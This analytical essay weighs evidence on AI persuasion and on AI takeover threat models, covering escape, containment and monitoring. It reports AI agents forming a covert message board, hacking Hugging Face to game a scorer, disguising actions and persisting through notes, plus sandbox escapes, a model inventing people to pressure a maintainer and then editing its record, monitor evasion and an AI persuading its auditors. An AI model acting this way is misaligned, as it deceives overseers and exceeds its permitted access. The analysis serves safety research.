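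### The cost in accuracy

An AI's claims tend to be less accurate when it packs a conversation with them. In *The levers of political persuasion*, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was prompted to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

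Participants in the later experiments rarely noticed false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Within a single conversation, then, inaccuracy reduces an AI's persuasiveness very little. It could reduce it much more over several years, because an adviser that got 38% of its claims wrong would struggle to build the record that Rushing's trusted AI relies on.

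### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* used real money, because participants can move a slider on an opinion scale without giving anything up. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

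Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Their two experiments involved 14,779 people, and in the second a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation would have been easy to miss.

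Of the eight strategies, arguing from facts was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

This matters for KAP's scenario, in which an AI depends on committed followers. An AI that was only moderately good at changing minds might still be very good at getting sympathisers to act, and most trials would miss this because they measure only opinions. But the actions in these experiments were easy, such as signing a petition, and people who will do that for a cause may not make any real sacrifice to keep an AI system running.

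### How long the effects last

Most of the change wears off. In *The levers of political persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their opinion experiments, and 2,782 responded. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

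An effect that persists for ten months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But a shift of 1.9 points is much smaller than the lasting change of values that KAP describes, so an AI trying to cause that change would have to keep talking to people.

Nearly all of these results come from a single conversation on an issue. Suppose that someone discussed the same issue with an AI every month, that each conversation moved them 13 points, and that 40% of the accumulated change remained by the next one. Their opinion would eventually alternate between about 22 points above its original level just after each conversation and about 9 points above it just before the next. The true figures could be much lower if people tire of hearing the same case, or higher if they come to trust the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the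 effect.

### Paid attention and missing opponents

Researchers paid people to take part in the experiments. In *The levers of political persuasion*, participants could stop after two turns without losing money, yet they continued for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. However, this doesn't show that they would have started it without being paid. Chen and colleagues found that AI conversations about immigration increased support for the model's position by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted no more than a minute, and an advertiser can show it to people who would never agree to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

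The trials also took place entirely in text, between strangers. People may be more persuasive face to face, where they can build rapport and their standing counts for more, and a friend has an advantage that crowd workers lack. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which video added little to the effect of political messages, so speech alone may not close the gap.

Participants also heard only one side. In most political disputes, an opponent replies and may have an equally good AI, so one-sided trials probably overstate what AI could do in an open contest. They are closer to KAP's unipolar scenario, in which no opponent would have an equally good AI.

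Warning people about a persuader's aims can weaken its effect, as an opponent can. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot running GPT-5.6 Terra. Without a warning, it moved opinions by 12.6 points. A label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, the effect halved to 6.3 points, and they became more willing to punish the campaign behind it.

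An AI trying to loosen its own restrictions would therefore have a good reason to hide that aim. Exposure would weaken its arguments but not make them useless. The disclosure in the experiment was also unusually complete, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people might get used to such warnings.

### Returns to size and training

*The levers of political persuasion* found that larger models were only modestly more persuasive than smaller ones. Each tenfold increase in the compute used for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, added about 1.6 points. The published version puts the effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points. If training compute grew 3.3-fold a year and nothing else changed, that effect would grow by about 0.8 points a year and take about 13 years to double. Among models that companies had refined with their own methods, larger ones were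 not reliably more persuasive.

Returns to model size also diminish for single written messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared messages from 24 models. According to the study's 2024 preprint, which involved 25,982 Americans, the best models were barely more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better only because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic more often. The best models already did both perfectly, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to reach a ceiling soon.

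That ceiling applied to messages, and conversations exceeded it. In *The levers of political persuasion*, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. Argyle (2025), however, reported that neither interaction with an AI nor tailoring a message to its reader was much more persuasive than one generic message. If the larger experiments are right, a plateau in one format is weak evidence of how persuasive AI can be in another.

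Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds, made more difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, which is slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers also tried two methods of their own:

- They trained models to imitate the most successful conversations. This had no clear effect.
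- They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most, and sent that one. This added 2.3 points for the open models, and raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

The second method added only about 0.6 points to companies' own models, perhaps because those models had less room to improve or because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter.

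*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) found nearly the opposite about methods. In the study, 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues. The researchers first trained a small open model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing persuasive tasks. Further training on persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 73%, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Then training the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations).

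One likely reason is that the pairs of arguments came from the same dataset as the previous stage, so the model had little left to learn from them. The study wasn't preregistered, and its GPT-4 texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, unlike in most other trials. The study supports the idea that post-training can make a small model more persuasive, but it is weak evidence about which method works best.

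Chen and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, because the models they tested beat campaign advertisements and an earlier Claude model had failed to do so. Their own rankings fit this conclusion only loosely, since Grok 4 had one of the highest scores on a difficult general-knowledge exam but was the least persuasive model overall.

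Results from 2026 look more like levelling off than acceleration. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from the 2025 experiments that an AI combining the best model, prompt and training would reach 15.9 points. The newer models in the contest with debaters reached about 13, and GPT-5.6 Terra reached 12.6 on issues chosen because people had been easy to persuade on them. The comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed.

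### Early arrival and the order of abilities

If persuasion improves little with scale, AI may get close to its maximum persuasiveness in short conversations while its other abilities are still improving quickly. If that maximum is high enough to sway a population, AI would be able to do so before it could take over. It may already be able to do this, in which case the length of the gap would depend almost entirely on how soon takeover becomes possible.

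The trials can't show whether AI has crossed that threshold. A 13-point shift after one conversation could be more than enough if an AI spoke to everyone regularly, but could matter little if few people wanted to listen. Measuring effects on whole electorates requires observing deployed systems.

A plateau in short conversations also might not carry over to longer relationships. None of these experiments tested the AI companion Barnes describes or the trusted AI adviser Rushing describes. The influence of such an AI could keep growing with its general ability, even if its arguments became no more persuasive.

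## Evidence from deployed systems on whether AI can move whole populations

Everyone in the persuasion trials had agreed to a conversation. A real campaign first has to get people's attention, and its effect then has to last until they vote or act. The average shift across a population is therefore roughly the shift per conversation, multiplied by the share of adults reached and by the share of the effect that remains by then.

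### From one conversation to an average shift

Suppose a conversation moves people 10 points on a 0-to-100 attitude scale, a campaign reaches 5% of adults, and 40% of the effect remains when it matters, which is about what one of the trials found after a month. The average shift across all adults is 10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. If only 14% remains, as in the longest follow-up, the shift is 0.07 points.

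An average shift of 5 points would take a 25-fold increase. Wider reach alone can't achieve this, because one conversation with each adult in the country would leave an average shift of only 4 points. But if people had a conversation every month that moved their opinions 10 points, with the same 40% persistence, their opinions would eventually stay at least 6.7 points above where they started.

| Assumptions | Average shift (points) |
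|---|---|
| One conversation with 5% of adults | 0.2 |
| One conversation with 50% of adults | 2 |
| One conversation with every adult | 4 |
| Monthly conversations with 5% of adults | 0.3 |
| Monthly conversations with 50% of adults | 3.3 |
| Monthly conversations with 75% of adults | 5 |

A shift in points on an attitude scale can't be converted directly into votes. If everyone moved up 5 points, the only people to change sides would be those who started less than 5 points below the midpoint, and they could be 10% of the population or none of it. Even those who changed sides might vote on some other issue, or not vote at all. A small shift can still decide a close election, but the lasting change of values in KAP's scenario would require something like the bottom row of the table.

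### Getting people to talk to the AI

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many people would have a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. In a survey experiment, a chatbot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with the bot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

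At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 additional supporters, or 0.04% of the people who saw it. This estimate may be too high. The researchers didn't measure opinion change among the Meta users but assumed the same effect as in the survey, whose participants had been more willing to engage with the chatbot. Newer models are more persuasive, but doubling the effect of each conversation would only raise the number of additional supporters to about 114,000.

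Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the chatbot would be as effective in the real world as in the survey, but that the video would be only 1% as effective. The median expert they consulted put the figure for video at 14%, which would reduce its cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

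A real campaign had a similar response rate. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, but the group reported no comparison with similar voters who received no texts. If the 10,000 conversations had the same lasting effect as those in the survey, they gained Taylor about 500 supporters.

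In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at a texting firm estimates that 5% to 10% of people reply to its bot and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. That would mean 0.5% to 2% of recipients have conversations of that length. The partner adds that a few people talk to the bot for hours. The firm sells this service, and its figures measure engagement, not changes of opinion.

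The best-known field test on social media took place on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and publicly credit any comment that changes it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there, and their draft, which became public in 2025, reported that the accounts earned this credit several times as often as human commenters. The researchers abandoned publication after users objected to the lack of consent. People visit this forum to hear opposing arguments, so the AI had no trouble getting attention. The comparison with human commenters was not randomised, and nobody checked whether the changes of mind lasted.

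### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

There are good figures for spending on AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026, but no measurement of the ads' effect on votes. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. It was only about 1.7% of the $10.8 billion in total political advertising that an industry firm had projected in Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026*.

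The spending estimate comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. By 11 October it had found 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The group said its total at that point was almost certainly an undercount, according to *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

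More than 90% of the $187 million supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists from both parties say the advertisements were not pivotal or memorable, and one suggests that many were too absurd to work. One advertisement showed a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies hiding inside a Trojan horse. These are the strategists' impressions, and a candidate can lose even if an advertisement gained votes. A proper test would show the advertisements in randomly chosen areas and compare the results with those elsewhere. NHPR also cites a survey in which 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, but their concern does not show that deepfakes did affect it.

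These advertisements are weak evidence of how persuasive AI itself is, because campaigns typically chose the message and used AI to produce the pictures. IBTimes UK quotes an advertising producer who says a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. Campaigns can therefore make more advertisements, but voters don't have more time to watch them.

### Covert influence operations

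AI companies also report on people who use their models to influence the public covertly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine such operations and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Four of them show that output and reach are only loosely connected.

| Who ran it | What they produced or ran | Category |
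|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| A Turkish company targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Four |

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through state media, which already had an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI.

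Two later cases also reached few people. A fake research institute run from Russia had Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but its posts typically got few views, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Another campaign, probably Chinese, blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

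These reports are better evidence about reach than about persuasion, because nobody compared the opinions of people who saw the content with those of similar people who didn't. They also cover only the operations that the companies caught, in several cases before an audience had formed, and the most successful operations may have gone unnoticed. Operators can also run models on their own computers, where no AI company can see the activity. OpenAI found signs of this in a Chinese operation that had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. So many staff would be surprising if AI had already made mass persuasion easy.

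### An audience that already exists

A general-purpose assistant would not need to buy advertisements or build fake accounts, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that these conversations can shift political views, sometimes without the chatbot being instructed to persuade. This could remove the main obstacle that Chen and colleagues identified, and it makes the number of monthly conversations in the calculation above feasible.

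No one knows whether anything like this is happening to whole populations. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would not settle the question, because the two groups also differ in age, education and many other ways. A company could test this by randomly giving some of its users a slightly different model and surveying everyone months later, but an outside researcher could not easily do so.

Most people also open an assistant for help with work or homework, so one that kept returning to politics would annoy them, and journalists would soon notice. Subtler influence, such as choosing which facts to mention, would be harder to detect but would probably move people less than the open argument in the trials. But people who change their minds may persuade their friends, and the arithmetic doesn't include that effect.

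Competition between assistants would reduce the net shift. If one AI moved half of all adults 10 points and 40% of the effect remained, the average shift across all adults would be 2 points. If an equally persuasive rival also moved 40% of adults 10 points the other way, and the same share of its effect remained, the net shift would be 0.4 points. Both sides in a dispute could also use the same company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company would then have considerable power, because it could decide which positions the model argues for.

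Distrust of AI may matter more outside the laboratory. In the trials, labelling a chatbot as AI did not change how persuasive it was, but those participants had already agreed to chat. A voter who dislikes AI can ignore the text message. One Texas programmer told NHPR that he takes an AI advertisement as a sign that its makers don't care about their work.

The people who reply also select themselves, and many may already agree with the campaign, which leaves fewer minds to change. However, the petition experiments suggest that sympathisers are the easiest people to move to action, so this self-selection might help a campaign that wants committed followers.

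### Whether people would defend an AI system

KAP's scenario requires supporters who would object if someone restricted the AI or shut it down. The nearest real case is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users found unusually warm. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested online, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

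OpenAI said before the second withdrawal that only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of attachment, because most users didn't pay and so had no access to the model, and some of those who chose it may just have preferred its writing. 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still several hundred thousand people, which is enough for a noisy protest but far below the 25% to 30% of the public in KAP's scenario.

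Nobody has compared these protests with the reaction to losing other familiar software, so it is unclear how much of the anger was specific to AI. OpenAI also lost little by bringing the model back. A government that had shut down an AI because it was dangerous would have much stronger reasons to refuse to restore it, and users might be less willing to defend it. But GPT-4o's users organised largely by themselves, and a system that deliberately cultivated its users' loyalty for years could have many more defenders.

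Criminals have already used AI to exploit attachment for money. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and human scammers then took over with ChatGPT's help. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. The victims gave up far more than a signature on a petition, but they believed the women were real, so their payments don't show that people would make sacrifices for an AI.

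### Persuading a few powerful people instead

The first GPT-4o protest succeeded because a small group of people at one company changed their minds. An AI that wanted fewer restrictions might likewise do better by focusing on the executives, officials or legislators who set them. Suppose a committee is one vote short of loosening a rule and two of its opponents are open to persuasion. If the AI has a 30% chance of persuading each one, independently of the other, it has a 51% chance of winning at least one vote, which would be enough to loosen the rule without any change in public opinion.

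Influence operators already aim at small audiences. Anthropic found people using Claude to ghost-write testimony that someone delivered in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council. The Turkish company behind the Malaysian operation sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic does not report a measured effect on a decision in either case. People chose the aims of all these operations, so the operations are not evidence that an AI would pursue this strategy for itself.

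Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could influence its auditors. Auditors have to read what the AI writes, so it would not have to compete for their attention. Rushing's argument about trusted advisers also applies here. In both cases, the AI would need access and a good record more than a large following.

But powerful people are harder to persuade in some ways. They usually have staff who can check a claim and opponents who will look for mistakes. An auditor who reports attempted manipulation could also get the system shut down, whereas most voters who notice it can only complain. And if voters or shareholders replace the people the AI has persuaded, their successors can restore the restrictions. Mass support would make that reversal harder, so an AI might first persuade a few people to give it wider access to the public, then use that access to build a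 following.

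## Tests and incidents that bear on seizing infrastructure and on containment

An AI that won wider access by persuading people would still need the ability to use it. To seize infrastructure permanently, it would have to break into other people's computers, keep its access, survive attempts to remove it, and eventually run the infrastructure without human workers. By December 2026, AI agents had broken into several organisations and kept some of their access for days. No known agent had survived a determined effort to remove it, and none could keep infrastructure running without human workers.

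### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation.

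OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other computers, and break into a target program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents found they could leave each other notes in a store of software packages they all used. About 1,200 agents joined this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

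Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task in the test. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

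The agents cooperated closely. Some assigned work to others, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the group useful information. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of their actions, apparently always as small experiments. They wanted to deceive the scorer, not people, but their disguises could also have misled the investigators.

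METR had far too much material to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to review it. METR can't rule out that the model gave a misleading account. The other model, which ran about 95% of the agents, was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and never intended to release.

### How long the agents went unchecked

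The agents had been leaving each other notes since long before the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left their first notes for one another | Nothing yet |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet, partly by using shared notes | One team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access |
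| 27 June | Used the board to move through the internal network | Staff traced an alert to the board but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software store | Took the store offline, replaced it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new board | Nothing yet |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research computing | Investigated an alert and shut the boards down |

The notes therefore went unnoticed for about two weeks but continued for nearly ten weeks, with a short break in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's detection tools raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff who looked into the activity decided that it was not serious enough to stop the test. Even in early July, the managers responsible for security incidents did not realise what the board was or why it mattered.

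The attack ended partly by accident. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, though it suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some agents noticed they had lost access, and in METR's examples they simply waited or told the board that the route was dead. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

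### Breaking in

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they went from a single server process to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. This is fast and skilled work, but Hugging Face is a much more exposed target than a power station or a weapons plant because it accepts uploads from the public.

Other AI agents got into real systems that summer without breaking out of containment. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* describes three cases in which Anthropic's models reached outside organisations' live systems because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood whether the test environment was connected to the internet. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reviews the incidents known by early August and finds that an AI broke out only in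 the Hugging Face attack. In the others, people had given the AI internet access, by mistake or on purpose.

Models that are better at hacking also help defenders, who can use them to find and repair flaws before an attacker does. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who says that each round of checking with Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. Even so, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many there as its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. Browsers with well-funded security teams will probably benefit, but the software in a water plant may go years without an update, so the flaws a model finds there may remain unrepaired.

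### Staying in and holding out

As of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being told to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The agents in the OpenAI incident persisted in another way, through notes that remained after each agent reached the limit of its budget and stopped. The agent that had started the July board gave its research to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. During the cleanup the next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

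A group of agents can thus keep a project going much longer than any one agent runs. But these agents ran on OpenAI's chips, and the servers they had taken over at Hugging Face only carried out instructions. Most of the attack ended when OpenAI's runs ended. To keep operating after its developer switched it off, an AI would need a copy of its model on powerful hardware elsewhere.

Alternatively, it could hide inside the developer's own systems, where the company would keep paying for its chips and electricity. This may be easier, since the agents of 19 July had already gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research computing. It would be one kind of rogue deployment. Even before the attack, METR had expected rogue deployments to become more robust within months.

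There is much less evidence about whether agents could hold out against people trying to remove them, because these agents were trying to get a good score, not to hold out. Hugging Face removed them two days after they first ran commands on its servers. OpenAI's first clean-up was less successful. Agents were communicating again the day after it resumed testing, but OpenAI had repaired only the weaknesses it knew about and had left the same kind of agent running. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model, which ended the incident. Governments can also still take a leading model away from its users. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in June the United States imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls by the end of the month.

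Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the July incident, but more capable, could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He thinks the botnet might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was writing in September 2026, so his 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027.

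He gives no probability and doesn't say how much more capable the agents would have to be. He bases the warning on AI progress having sped up since the summer, and uses it to argue that companies should slow down. Such a botnet would go far beyond the July incident, in which agents took over parts of one company and lost them within days. It would have to keep control of millions of machines whose owners use different software, have different habits, and vary in how willing they are to disconnect a machine.

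Even if Amodei is right, a persistent botnet would not be a takeover. Owners could still disconnect and wipe their machines, though the disruption would be terrible. The AI directing the botnet would probably need a data centre, which people could look for. But an AI that controlled most of the internet might be much less deterred by the risk of shutdown than the cautious AI KAP describes.

### What the timing shows about the order of the abilities

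The attack came about a month after the news that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters. That order is weak evidence that persuasion arrived first, because the dates on which people learned of these abilities are a poor guide to when AI acquired them. Most of the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments took place around November 2025. Kumari notes that in April 2026 Anthropic was already limiting access to a model because of its hacking ability. Nobody knows whether an earlier model, given the same impossible tasks and the same means of communication, would have attacked anyone.

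Both results also concern weak forms of the abilities. The strong forms would be swaying a population, rather than out-arguing an expert in a 14-minute chat, and seizing infrastructure, rather than breaking into a company for two days. The weak forms appeared within about a year of each other, which counts against persuasion being far ahead. The strong forms could still arrive years apart, in either order.

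One incident from the same month involved both abilities. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. Transformer reports that after someone pointed out that the code was harmful, the model edited its earlier activity to look innocent, but the attack failed.

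In this case the AI had to persuade someone in order to hack something, and it failed. This was a single attempt on a specialist whose role includes refusing bad code, and a model can try the same thing on thousands of projects. But it helps correct the impression left by the trials, in which people had little reason to refuse the AI.

### Sandbox tests and risk ratings

In KAP's scenario, something has to hold AI back between persuasion and takeover, and containment is one candidate. Anthropic's 2026 assessments suggest that containment was becoming more important. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk of harm from misaligned behaviour by its Mythos Preview model as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to develop safeguards faster to keep risks low. For Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) kept the rating at "very low", after correcting a summary that had mistakenly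 said "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings to "low" in August. It gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November.

These ratings are a company's judgements about its own products, and the words don't correspond to published probabilities. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

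Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
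| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement in a short time, and other results support it. Anthropic replayed the open-source project incident from shortly before the attack. Mythos 5 attacked again in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In the cases that Mondaq describes, Opus 4.7 identified the systems it had reached as real and continued anyway, Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the false conclusion that they were simulated, and a newer research model stopped. Training can evidently make a model less prone to break out.

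It may also make a model better at recognising tests. Mythos 5.2 produced text saying it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A rate of 3.1% is about 56 of 1,800 scenarios. The same rate would mean many escapes for a model that millions of people use, though ordinary work seldom provides such a strong incentive to escape.

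### Whether monitors would notice

Developers often have one AI system monitor another's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, so that people can stop the second system before it does damage. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make AI monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

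*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives the study's main figures. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

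Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs. The 45% figure excludes those refusals, and across all runs it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

Anthropic's 3.1% and AISI's 45% are consistent because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure is how often the model left a sandbox without being asked, and AISI's is how often it escaped undetected when it tried. Together, they suggest that the model is less inclined to escape than its predecessors and better at escaping unnoticed. Such a model is safe as long as its inclinations don't change, so safety depends more on training and less on the sandbox.

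Monitors that read a model's reasoning could catch more, but only if the model writes its reasoning down. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. METR learned why the agents had attacked Hugging Face largely by reading what the agents had written to themselves. If later agents did more of their planning without writing it down, investigators might be unable to learn why they acted as they did, even if they could see what the agents had done.

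### What containment would have to achieve

Containment is a speed-bump that fits KAP's scenario particularly well, because it can slow seizure without slowing persuasion. A chatbot confined to a system that outputs only text can still argue with millions of people. If developers isolated their models this way, the intermediate period could last as long as the isolation did, however capable the models became.

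Isolation has to work nearly every time. If each serious attempt to escape and stay hidden has probability *f* of success, and there are *N* independent attempts a year, the chance that containment holds all year is (1 − *f*)^*N*. If *f* is 1%, the chance of holding against a hundred attempts is 37%. For a 90% chance of holding against a thousand, *f* must be no higher than about 1 in 9,500. But attempts by AI agents are not independent, because agents can share what they learn. In July, after one agent showed that a method worked, hundreds of others adopted it.

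Containment must also work at every leading developer. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance per year of containing its AI systems, the chance that all five succeeded would be 59% over one year and 21% over three.

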